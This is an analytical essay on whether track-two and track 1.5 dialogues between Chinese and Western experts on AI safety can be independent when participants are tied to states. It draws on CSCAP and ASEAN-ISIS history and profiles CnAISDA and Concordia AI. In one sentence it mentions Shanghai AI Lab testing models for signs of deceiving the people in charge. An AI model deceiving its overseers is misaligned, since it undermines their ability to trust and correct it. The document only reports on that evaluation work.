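# Independence of track-two dialogues on AI safety when participants are linked to states

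## What track-two dialogues are and what independence means

Track-two dialogues are unofficial meetings at which experts from rival countries discuss problems that divide their governments. The participants are mostly academics, think-tank researchers, and retired diplomats and military officers, and they speak for themselves. American and Soviet scientists met this way during the Cold War to talk about nuclear weapons, and Indians and Pakistanis have since held similar meetings, as have Israelis and Arabs. In the 2020s, experts began holding track-two dialogues on artificial intelligence (AI), most of them between Americans and Chinese.

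Some of these meetings end in a joint statement on the dangers of advanced AI. Many of the participants work for state-funded institutions, hold government appointments, or needed permission to attend, so readers can't assume the statement shows what experts think apart from politics. To judge how independent it is, they have to look at how the meeting worked.

### The three tracks

Track one is official talks between governments. Track two is unofficial talks between people who speak in a personal capacity and often have close contacts in government. In track 1.5, serving officials take part in a private capacity alongside non-officials.

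The boundary between track 1.5 and track two is loose. *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (Kaye, 2005), a study of Middle Eastern and South Asian security dialogues, rejects the broadest definition of track two, which would include business contacts and citizen exchanges. Kaye instead requires that the talks aim to solve a policy problem and that participants have some access to policymakers. She concedes that this comes close to what others call "track one and a half". On her account, a meeting without such access is just an academic conference, so the fact that participants know officials doesn't settle whether a dialogue is independent.

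Kaye also borrows a distinction between "hard" and "soft" track two. Hard track two helps governments negotiate an agreement, as the secret Israeli–Palestinian talks in Oslo did in the early 1990s. In soft track two, participants exchange views and information so that each side better understands the other's position. The AI dialogues mostly look soft. This matters for independence because a soft dialogue can still be useful when its members disagree with their governments, whereas a hard negotiation is of little use unless the people in it can speak for their governments.

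Some events fit none of the labels. *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (A News, 2026) describes a "political dialogue" in Beijing that November about US-China relations in general. The Chinese participants came from government agencies, think tanks, universities and civil society organisations, and the Americans came from political parties, business and strategic circles.

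### One meeting, from invitation to readout

A convener is the organisation that sets a meeting's agenda, chooses the participants and runs the event. It is usually a think tank or a university. Many bilateral dialogues have a convener on each side, each inviting its own nationals. The National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, an American non-profit, runs several track-two series. It has worked on policy exchanges since 1972, according to *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), a report by the broadcaster NPR published by KPBS.

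The convener needs money for flights, hotels and interpreters. Kaye lists foundations, NGOs, universities and governments as funders, and most of the funders in the regions she studied were Western. In South Asia, foreign funding raised suspicions of outside interference, even where the participants were committed to the dialogue.

A retired professor can often accept an invitation to a dialogue without asking permission, but someone who works for a ministry, a military academy or a state laboratory may have to ask a superior first, and may also have to clear a paper or talking points. The conveners agree on the agenda together, which gives each a chance to keep a topic off it.

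The sessions commonly run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. This protects a speaker who departs from the official line from being quoted by name in a newspaper. It gives much less protection against a colleague in the same delegation who reports to the ministry. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and joined several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, gave KPBS another reason for candour, saying that nobody felt a need to reach a consensus that would become public.

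If the group wants to publish, someone drafts a readout (a short public account of the meeting) or a consensus text, which all participants or both delegations have to accept. At this point, the draft may go to people who did not attend the meeting.

Last, participants debrief officials. South East Asia has formal channels for this. In the Middle East and South Asia, Kaye found, people used personal connections or wrote articles; one Jordanian told her he had briefed up to fifty officials. Officials also influence the meetings. Before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, Sarah Beran, the National Committee's incoming president, said the committee was considering how to build its next meeting around whatever the two presidents said together. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chose to speak to the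 committee about the governments' own AI dialogue.

### How many AI dialogues there are, and the official talks beside them

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, keeps a database of these meetings. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight track 1.5 and track two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. The report also counted at least 40 dialogues on all subjects between the United States and China alone. Most participants were foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer scientists and company representatives.

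In September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Concordia AI counts 12 "Track IIs" between China and the West. He mentions the number while describing unofficial talks on AI safety over the previous two years, but he does not say whether it includes track 1.5 dialogues, dialogues on other AI topics, or dialogues that have since stopped. It would therefore be a mistake to treat it as a count of dialogues on frontier safety. The increase from eight to 12 could reflect growth, a change in what Concordia AI counts, or both.

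Official talks have been rarer. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start them in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's foreign ministry led one side and the White House National Security Council and State Department the other, and they issued no joint statement (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, 2026). In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years passed without another round. On 19 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Bessent declared it established on 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). China's commerce ministry described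 the September exchange as the first on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so this channel is different from the Geneva one. Days later in Washington, the presidents agreed to set up what CBS News called a safety channel for alerts about AI incidents (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The governments set their next round for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Shortly before that date, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks contains that agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

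### Kinds of state link

A state-linked participant is someone whose employer, funding, appointment, past office or permission to attend depends on a government. This definition covers both a serving colonel and a professor at a public university in California, so we can learn little from the label alone. The links differ in what the government can take away, how quickly it can act, and whether it would do so over something said at a meeting.

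Governments have the most direct leverage over participants who work for a ministry, the armed forces or a ruling party, because a superior can damage their careers over one remark. Kaye describes officials who attended unofficially but still felt they had to repeat conventional positions, for fear of censure at home. Governments usually have less leverage over university employees, depending on how far tenure and the courts protect them.

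Funding gives a state influence over a researcher through the researcher's institute. A ministry that dislikes what a researcher said can decline to renew the institute's grant, but it may have to wait until the grant runs out, and an institute with several funders can survive the loss.

An appointment, such as a seat on an advisory committee, may be unpaid, but losing it means losing access and standing. A subtler problem is that governments tend to appoint people who already agree with them, and who therefore follow the official line without being pressured.

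Past office seems to be the weakest link to a state, because the state has less left to withdraw. Still, some former officials hope to return to office and some participants may rise to higher office later, which gives them reasons to be careful. I. K. Gujral, for example, took part in an India–Bangladesh dialogue before he became India's foreign minister and then its prime minister.

A state can constrain people it neither pays nor appoints by requiring them to get permission to travel or speak. By refusing permission, it can keep people who would have said something awkward out of the meeting. An outsider who sees a delegation agree cannot tell whether its members were free to disagree or whether those who would have disagreed were excluded.

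### Four tests of independence

Outsiders cannot see most of this pressure directly, so they have to look at how a dialogue is set up. Four tests cover the main points at which a government can gain influence over the dialogue.

1. **Who selects the participants?** A convener that invites individuals by name, and refuses substitutes, leaves a government less room than one that asks a ministry for nominations. A veto counts as selection too.
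2. **Who pays?** A sole funder can end the dialogue. Kaye tells of a group of Egyptians, Israelis and Jordanians, under Egyptian sponsorship, that discussed nuclear arms. Israeli officials suspected Egypt of using it to divide Israeli academics from their government, and tried to persuade Washington to stop funding the project.
3. **Who approves the text?** It may be the participants alone, their institutions, or officials who did not attend. A dialogue that publishes nothing avoids this problem, at the price of leaving outsiders nothing to examine.
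4. **Can a member contradict his or her own government?** The best evidence is a member who did so by name and came back for the next meeting. The Chatham House Rule hides most such cases.

Only the fourth test matters in itself. The other three are useful because outsiders can more often tell whether a dialogue passes them, but they are imperfect substitutes. A privately funded group of hand-picked individuals may still censor itself, and a government-funded panel may still criticize the government.

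### Why a comparison with official policy proves little

Comparing the text with government policy would be quicker, but it is an unreliable test of independence, because independent authors can agree with a government and mouthpieces can depart from its stated policy.

An independent expert may agree with the government. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen, who directs a Chinese laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, argued against American company heads' calls to slow AI development, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* (2026), a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. The Chinese government also objects to measures that could stop China from catching up. Gao's remarks could simply repeat the official view, but he may have reached that view himself, as the head of a laboratory in the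 country that is behind, or helped to form it as an adviser.

Agreement with the official line can be very weak evidence that a speaker is under instruction, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a participant under instruction repeats the official line 95 times in 100, and that a free expert from the same country agrees with it 80 times in 100. Hearing agreement then raises the odds that the speaker is under instruction by a factor of 95/80, or about 1.2. Disagreement seems to be much stronger evidence, because the free expert disagrees 20 times in 100 and the instructed participant only 5, so hearing it raises the odds of independence by a factor of four.

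Trial balloons weaken the evidence from that second calculation. A trial balloon is an idea that a government floats through unofficial participants so that it can disown the idea. If participants under instruction depart from their government's line 15 times in 100, because the government wants to see how the other side reacts, the factor of four shrinks to 20/15, or about 1.3.

Governments use track two to float ideas. China cut off direct military talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told KPBS that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about the level and topics of resumed talks before returning to formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in 2023. Someone who heard those ideas in a dialogue could easily have thought they were a scholar's own.

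Press reports can make an idea's origin even less clear. In October 2026, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a Chinese commentary account on Weibo, previewed the November round of official talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Its sources included core participants in US–China track two and someone close to China's negotiating team. It listed three likely directions for the talks without attributing them to any one of these people.

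The timing of a view and whether participants suffered for holding it are better evidence of independence. Publishing an idea before their government held it is some evidence, and sticking to it after their government rejected it is stronger evidence. Speakers don't suffer at home for floating a trial balloon, so a view that did hurt its holder is unlikely to be one.

### Are state links a defect?

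On one view, track-two dialogues are useful precisely because participants with links to the state can carry ideas to people who can act on them. Kaye reports that the India–Bangladesh dialogue helped to settle a dispute over the Ganges, largely because members such as Gujral moved into office. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, credits "years of quiet dialogue" at the track-two level with making the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons possible. This is weaker evidence than the Ganges case, because he took part in such dialogues and the two governments had their own reasons to agree. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank that also runs track-two dialogues, says only that the talks need some government support on both sides to work. According to Kaye, independent-minded people without connections often end up talking to people who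 already agree with them.

Others argue that links to states turn a dialogue into a second channel for official positions. Kaye cites analysts of Asia-Pacific and South Asian dialogues who thought participants were too close to their governments to bring in anything new. Herman Kraft, writing about Asian security dialogues, called the tension between closeness to government and distance from it the "autonomy dilemma".

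A poll by Kimmel offers some evidence against the "second channel" view. He asked veterans of official US–China talks and people in track-two work on AI safety to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue. The veterans gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to close security holes in open-source software. The track-two group was more hopeful on nearly every topic, so its members do not simply share the negotiators' outlook. But people can be optimistic about talks without contradicting their government, and those who expect talks to fail probably don't volunteer for them.

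Kaye found that direct influence on policy was rare even where participants had good contacts, which also weakens the case for closeness. A dialogue can give up much of its freedom and get little in return. Passing messages is still useful when official channels are shut, as they were after Pelosi's visit. But if the participants were passing messages, their joint text is poor evidence of what experts on the two sides would have concluded on their own.

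## Asian security dialogues: CSCAP and ASEAN-ISIS

Kraft worked out the autonomy dilemma by studying CSCAP and ASEAN-ISIS, two networks of Asian security experts, one of which he belonged to. *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Ball and Kwa 2010) reprints his 2000 article with a 2009 postscript, alongside histories and other assessments. The two networks have left an unusually detailed record, so outsiders can see who sat on many of the national committees and know of some drafts that members blocked.

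### The two networks

ASEAN-ISIS, the ASEAN Institutes of Strategic and International Studies, is an association of think tanks from member states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The institutes founded it in Bali in 1984. By 2000 it had eight members, including the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta and an institute at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok. Some of the newer members were government agencies. From 1993, representatives of the institutes met ASEAN's foreign ministers every year.

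The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) is larger than ASEAN-ISIS, which was among the main sponsors when institutes from ten countries set up CSCAP in 1993. By 2009 it had 21 member committees, most of which combine scholars with officials who attend in a private capacity. The committees send people to study groups, which draft short policy memoranda. A steering committee, on which all member committees sit, approves the memoranda and sends them to the ASEAN Regional Forum. The Forum is an official body, founded in 1994, in which Southeast Asian governments discuss security with China, the United States, Russia and others.

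CSCAP's founders more or less built the tension between independence and official involvement into its design. They wanted the council to be free of official control so that it could discuss subjects too delicate for diplomats, but they also wanted officials to take part, because this would attract government resources and make governments more likely to value the results.

Each committee decided for itself how to balance the two aims. Sheldon Simon, an American political scientist, interviewed members of eleven committees in 2000 and 2001 and found that their arrangements differed greatly.

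| Committee | Who chose the members | Links to government |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Any specialist on Asian security could join by paying the dues | No government subsidy; money came from foundations and dues |
| Australia | A university research centre invited them | About 10 of 35 members were officials |
| Canada | The two co-chairs | About 6 of 30 members were senior officials; most of the money came from government |
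| Singapore | Members came by invitation from think tanks, universities and government | A defence ministry think tank housed and funded the committee |
| China | A core group of two senior diplomats, a general and a State Council official | 30 of 45 members came from government agencies or their think tanks; the foreign ministry vetted the experts sent to working groups |

See Seng Tan, another scholar of the region's security, asked whether networks like these are civil society or civil service. On Simon's evidence, the answer depends on the committee. The American one was close to a private club, while he could hardly tell track one from track two in China's. The institution behind Russia's committee in 2009 was the foreign ministry. A memorandum that all the committees accept therefore combines the views of people with very different amounts of freedom, and readers cannot tell from the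 text which views come from the freer participants.

The American arrangement also had a drawback. Members usually had to pay their own way to working groups, so those who attended were not always the best experts on the subject.

CSCAP can approve a memorandum without full agreement if every committee can live with it, and a committee that dislikes a passage can register a reservation. In 1997, CSCAP issued guidelines on maritime cooperation although some members objected to the parts on naval cooperation and surveillance. But in 2004 it dropped a memorandum on terrorism after several drafts because no consensus was in sight. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist and former CSCAP co-chair, writes that many committees remained "beholden to their Track 1 positions".

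Officials could also influence a text without attending the meeting. In 2002, when the co-chairs circulated a draft statement on the future of the Regional Forum, some committees consulted their foreign ministries before commenting.

### Kraft's argument

Kraft argues that track two needs access to ministers and privileged information to influence governments, but that the effort to keep this access weakens its ability to think beyond the interests that bind official negotiators.

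Track-two networks lose some independence when government agencies join them, because the agencies tend to behave like government representatives. They also lose some by relying on government support. Governments give track-two work money and political backing as long as it reinforces their policies, and they can withdraw both. In 1998, Jusuf Wanandi threatened to close the Jakarta centre because he felt that political support for it was fading.

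Who gets invited also matters. Organisers kept inviting the same people, whose idea of security centred on the state. Kraft writes that when the 1997 financial crisis ruined livelihoods across the region, the networks were not equipped to deal with the kind of insecurity it caused.

His best example is from Cambodia. In 1997, shortly before the country was due to join ASEAN, Hun Sen seized full power in a coup. Some members of ASEAN-ISIS drafted a statement criticizing him. Others objected that it would violate ASEAN's principle of non-interference in its members' internal affairs, and the association never issued it, though copies reached some foreign ministers. The critics could therefore tell governments what they thought, but not publicly under the association's name. Someone who read only ASEAN-ISIS's published statements would not have known that some of its members had condemned the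 coup.

Kraft concluded that if the trend continued, track two would stop producing policy ideas and would only supply governments with information and analysis. He looked for a remedy in "track three", the activist groups and NGOs that campaign on subjects such as human rights and development. These groups could speak freely, but few officials listened to them. The groups also lacked expertise on security, and quarrels broke up many of their networks. Kraft hoped that the two tracks could help each other, with the institutes carrying the activists' ideas to officials and the activists pushing the institutes to think more independently. He doubted that ASEAN-ISIS could solve the problem from within while government bodies were members, and suggested that some institutes might have to do more of their work outside it.

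### Simon's and Job's more favourable findings

Simon (2001), in *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific*, judged CSCAP more favourably on much the same facts. He asked whether it worked as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts whose knowledge shapes what governments want, and found some support for this in three areas: innovation, early warning and consensus building. For example, a CSCAP working group wrote a model for defence white papers, the documents in which governments explain their military plans. Mongolia and Vietnam used the model for theirs, and China used parts of it.

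But Simon also found that the experts tended to limit their ideas to what they believed governments would accept, and that national differences often outweighed scholarly objectivity. Kraft had described nearly the same thing, and the two differ mainly over how to weigh it. Simon gives CSCAP credit for the proposals that the Regional Forum took up. That is a reasonable measure of influence but a poor measure of independence, because a network that limited its proposals to suit officials would do well on it. Most of his interviewees also sat on CSCAP committees and had an interest in its success, though a prominent South Korean member told him that the epistemic community had "become static".

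In a 2003 study, Brian Job, a political scientist in Canada, argued that track two had gradually changed how the region's governments understood their own interests. He thought it had helped win acceptance for cooperative security, the idea that rivals can make themselves safer by reassuring each other. If he is right, the networks' access gave them influence that wouldn't show up in a count of adopted proposals. That influence is hard to separate from other causes, though, since the end of the Cold War gave governments their own reasons to talk. Job agreed with Kraft that track two needed to include civil society voices.

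Nearly everyone in this dispute had a role in the networks. Job co-chaired CSCAP from 2002 to 2004. Kraft was co-chairing a CSCAP study group on climate change in 2009, nine years after his critique. That CSCAP kept him on counts in its favour, but the fourth test concerns criticism of one's own government, and Kraft had criticized the networks instead.

### China's terms for joining CSCAP

A main reason for creating CSCAP was to draw China into multilateral security talks. Its founders also thought an unofficial forum would be a safe place to deal with Taiwan. China agreed to join only if CSCAP never discussed China-Taiwan relations and Taiwan had no committee of its own. The other committees accepted these terms, and China became a member in December 1996.

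China could insist because the Regional Forum held that any track-two activity it recognised should include all its members. CSCAP's members gave up a subject because, without China, CSCAP risked losing its official audience.

Taiwanese scholars could take part as individuals, but two years passed before any attended a working group. Guidelines from 2004 normally limited them to two in each study group and required CSCAP to describe them as coming from "Taipei, China" or "Chinese Taipei". In 2009, China's committee presented similar terms for CSCAP's general conference, including a list of Taiwanese scholars approved in advance. Kraft acknowledges that opening the conference to them at all was progress.

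CSCAP fails the first test because a list of approved names is a veto over individuals. The second test would have missed the problem, since China's leverage came from being indispensable and apparently not from funding. The third test would also have missed it. The ban kept Taiwan out of the discussions, so there was never a text to approve or block. As for the fourth, a Chinese member who disagreed with Beijing about Taiwan had no opportunity to say so in a CSCAP meeting.

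China was less successful in limiting CSCAP's work on the South China Sea. The steering committee took no position on the Spratly Islands, which several countries claim, because China objected strongly. The maritime working group commissioned papers on the dispute anyway. In one of them, Mark Valencia of the East-West Center, an American research institute, set out several ways for the claimants to manage the area together. An author writing under his own name could go further than the steering committee, which had to speak for all members.

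### Preventive diplomacy

Preventive diplomacy is diplomatic action to keep disputes from turning into armed conflict, or to keep a conflict from spreading. The Regional Forum chose this subject itself. Preventive diplomacy was the second of three stages in its 1995 plan, and the Forum asked CSCAP for suggestions.

In early 1999, a CSCAP working group held a workshop in Bangkok just before a meeting of the Regional Forum's officials. People from 19 of the Forum's 22 members attended. Specialists debated the subject in open session with officials, who took part in a private capacity. A smaller group of non-governmental specialists then drafted a definition and a set of principles. The full workshop made minor changes and passed the draft to the officials' meeting. The Forum adopted a modified version in 2001.

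Simon treats this as one of CSCAP's main successes, and it shows that unofficial experts can write something governments will adopt. But he also calls the principles "extremely cautious". They cover disputes between states, require the consent of the parties, and rule out coercion and interference in internal affairs. Yet two of the three cases Simon describes from the workshop were internal conflicts, in Cambodia and the Philippines. The experts had looked at civil conflict and then endorsed principles that largely leave it out. They may have thought the principles should be limited in this way, but experts writing what they expected governments to accept would have chosen the same limits.

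The results on the four tests are mixed. Non-officials wrote the first draft, which is better than having officials write it, but the national committees, some of which answered to ministries, chose who attended. CSCAP expected whoever proposed a topic to fund the work, which favoured committees with government or foundation backing. Officials had two chances to change the text, first as workshop participants and then as representatives of their governments. The case provides little evidence on the fourth test, because nobody had to contradict a government to support such cautious principles.

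The Regional Forum was slow to put preventive diplomacy into practice. In November 2009, more than eight years after the Forum adopted the principles, a Thai official was still suggesting that CSCAP examine what measures it might take.

### The human rights colloquium

In 1994, ASEAN-ISIS began holding a yearly colloquium on human rights, a subject that Southeast Asian governments preferred to treat as an internal matter. Their position was clear in 1999, after violence in East Timor, which Indonesia had ruled. Several ASEAN governments agreed to send peacekeepers once Indonesia's president asked for them, but all of ASEAN's members voted against a UN resolution calling for an international investigation.

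ASEAN did not set up a human rights commission until 2009, fifteen years after the first ASEAN-ISIS colloquium on human rights. The experts were less far ahead of their governments than those dates suggest, because ASEAN's foreign ministers had already said in 1993 that they should consider a regional human rights body. The colloquium helped by keeping the subject under discussion while governments did little about it.

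The ASEAN-ISIS colloquium does fairly well on the tests of independence. The institutes ran it themselves, so a ministry that disliked the subject could not simply leave it off the agenda. Some of ASEAN-ISIS's work on neglected subjects also had money from outside the region. Canada supported a regular session on gender and international security from 1996. A colloquium can be worthwhile without a joint statement, so its members need not face the kind of objection that stopped the statement on Cambodia. A participant who discussed abuses in a neighbouring country was already straining the principle of non-interference. CSCAP was more timid. When one of its working groups met in Seoul in December 1999 to discuss that principle, no one challenged its basic validity, though members accepted some exceptions.

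Still, Kraft judged that human rights and similar subjects remained marginal to the networks' work. Marzuki Darusman, a regular at the colloquium who later became Indonesia's attorney-general, seems to have thought that track two was not enough. He called for a separate "third track" human rights mechanism involving civil society.

### CSCAP moves closer to the Regional Forum

For a time, officials seemed more concerned about CSCAP's independence than CSCAP was. In 1999, Regional Forum officials turned down a proposal for a formal link. In January 2000, the top civil servant in Thailand's foreign ministry wrote to CSCAP's co-chairs that any link should stay informal, to avoid compromising CSCAP's "integrity and independence". He also wanted to leave the Forum free to work with other groups. Two years later, the co-chairs asked for CSCAP to be officially recognized as the body that supports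 the Forum on track two.

By 2009, CSCAP's co-chairs were regularly attending officials' meetings, and its study groups were timing their own meetings to coincide. An internal review that year advised CSCAP to choose subjects that the Regional Forum was studying, but also to give early warning of new threats.

CSCAP had reason to value its access because it had come to face competition from other dialogues. Brendan Taylor and Anthony Milner, writing in Ball and Kwa's collection, cite an estimate of more than 150 track-two channels in the region. They also describe richer competitors such as the Shangri-La Dialogue, which a London think tank set up in 2002 to bring defence ministers together.

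In his 2009 postscript, Kraft accepts that CSCAP's closer relationship with the Forum had "borne fruit", since reports by some CSCAP groups had become prominent in the Forum's meetings. He also notes that CSCAP's leaders admitted that government institutes ran many of the committees, but that they responded by tying CSCAP more closely to the Forum. He finds this curious but no longer proposes a solution, and writes that track two might have to live with the dilemma.

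## State links of Chinese and American participants

China's best-known experts on AI safety work at universities and state-backed laboratories. It is harder to tell how far the government controls them than it was for the diplomats and the general who ran China's CSCAP committee. In February 2025, several of the experts' employers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Experts and officials both had reasons to want the association, which these employers call China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

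### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies whose work includes testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace how a small group of Chinese experts came to want one too. The group included Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. All three work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was also involved.

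In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference spoke in favour of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", though they did not say which risks it should cover.

Foreigners then gave the experts a more practical argument. The Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, due that November. According to Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), foreign contacts in AI policy told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. China did not want to be left out. Even an official who found the idea of AI escaping human control far-fetched could see a reason to attend.

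Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the new body. He doesn't name them, but his overview of the bureaucracy suggests several candidates. The Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces China's binding AI rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology had sent a vice-minister to the first AI safety summit, in Britain. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees institutes that test models. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, had the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries.

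Experts and their institutions also competed. Singer and colleagues describe new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites whose operators claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute before any existed. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and presented a similarly named body at the United Nations in September.

The Chinese government settled on an association of existing organisations, CnAISDA, so it did not have to choose one over the others. CnAISDA was launched publicly alongside the Paris AI summit, three months after the meeting that China had hoped to join.

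### What is known of its place under the NDRC

Fu wrote at the time of the launch that CnAISDA had been "established with government support". State media covered it extensively, but no official had yet endorsed it in public, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In July 2025, CnAISDA ran a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Huo Fupeng, who directs a research centre at the NDRC, said that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first public confirmation by an official.

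Sheehan goes further, writing that CnAISDA is not formally part of the government but that he and others "were told that it is under the NDRC". This is consistent with Huo's appearance at the session, but it is hearsay, and it is unclear what "under" means. The NDRC might approve CnAISDA's statements and choose its leaders, or it might only have sponsored the application. Outsiders have no firmer evidence of who approves the association's texts.

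CnAISDA did not seem to have its own budget or staff when Singer and colleagues looked in mid-2025. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. By contrast, the British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. Having no budget to lose would give CnAISDA little protection from state pressure, because its members themselves depend on the state.

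### The institutions behind the experts

The table lists the institutions roughly in order of their closeness to the government, closest first. All except Concordia AI are founding members of CnAISDA.

| Institution | Link to the Chinese state | Prominent figure |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Yu Xiaohui |
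| Chinese Academy of Sciences, Institute of Automation | Part of the national research academy | Zeng Yi |
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Government-backed research centre | None prominent in CnAISDA |
| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed laboratory | Zhou Bowen |
| Tsinghua University | Leading public university | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
| Concordia AI | Calls itself independent; advises government bodies | Brian Tse |

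The ranking is rough because one person often has several links. Zeng is a professor at a state academy, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, and directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. He has also served on a UN advisory body. If he contradicted the government, he would put more than one position at risk.

Both Tsinghua University and individuals there have links to the state. Singer and colleagues write that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national objectives. Xue heads an institute on the international governance of AI and once chaired an advisory body to the science ministry. Fu leads the Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held dialogues with American think tanks. Yao runs the university's College of AI, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in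 a public letter.

Yao has spoken bluntly despite these links. At the 2024 World AI Conference, a flagship state event, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Officials do not use such language, but *The State of AI Safety in China* records that six months earlier Premier Li Qiang had spoken at Davos of red lines that AI must not cross. Yao was going further than the government in a direction it had already taken, which is safer than opposing it.

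Shanghai AI Lab provides a somewhat better test. In July 2025 it published an analysis of 18 leading models, including Chinese ones, that looked for signs of dangers such as helping with biological weapons and deceiving the people in charge. A lab that existed only to flatter Chinese industry would be unlikely to publish such an analysis. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a follow-up by Singer and his co-authors, notes that the lab even used testing software from the British institute. The government seems to have had no objection, though, since Huo held up the lab's approach to safety as an example at the session CnAISDA ran in July.

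A state link can also lead foreign governments to impose restrictions. In March 2025, the United States placed BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and transfers of technology with foreign organisations that Washington considers a security risk. The listing does not forbid conversation, but on a technical subject such as AI it is hard to say when conversation becomes a transfer of technology, and AI Frontiers expects a chilling effect. An American scientist might therefore avoid a meeting with BAAI that neither government has banned. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that removal from the list was the goodwill gesture Chinese contacts most often requested.

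### Concordia AI

Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, calls it an "independent social enterprise" in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Partnership on AI, an international association that Concordia AI has joined, lists it as having offices in Beijing and Singapore. A social enterprise is a business or non-profit that earns money for a social purpose, so the label doesn't show how Concordia AI is registered or who funds it. A job advertisement, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, includes consulting among the team's activities, which suggests that clients supply some of the organisation's income. The advertised salary is US$76,000 to US$108,000, so the organisation doesn't run on a very small budget. Unless outsiders know who the clients and donors are, they can't tell whether any of them could silence Concordia AI by withdrawing their money.

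In the same interview, Tse says that Concordia AI takes part in national standards committees and gives expert advice to government bodies. Concordia also co-wrote Shanghai AI Lab's framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Before founding the organisation, Tse worked with BAAI on ethics principles. These links resemble those of a Western policy group that wants regulators to listen to it, and they give Concordia a similar reason to be tactful, because a group that embarrasses a ministry may not be invited back.

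Concordia AI also has unusually strong ties abroad. Around 2019, Tse advised OpenAI on how to release its early language models, and SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025) lists him as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Kwan Yee Ng, who manages Concordia AI's work on track-two dialogues, previously worked with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi at Peking University, according to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. These ties give the organisation more than one audience to satisfy and make it less dependent on Beijing's approval, but they could also make Beijing suspicious of it.

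Tse's organisation has so far had little reason to disagree with the Chinese government. Asked whether advocates of international cooperation are a beleaguered minority in China, as they often feel in the United States, Tse said, "I feel pretty mainstream". That is encouraging for cooperation, but it also means the organisation's independence has not been tested on its main cause, which the government favours. Tse came closest to criticism when he said he was often surprised by how little governments were doing about people's fear of losing work to AI.

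Concordia AI's publications supply much of what foreigners know about AI safety in China, but it takes part in some of the events it reports on. It has also briefed the Brookings Institution, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Google DeepMind. In July 2025, Tse signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Concordia AI's newsletter disclosed this and called the meeting a sign of "a growing consensus". That same month, Concordia AI ran a workshop with Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment, the American think tank that had published Singer and colleagues' study of CnAISDA. The people who describe this field mostly know and work with one another, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, though their facts may well be right.

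### Controls on travel and speech

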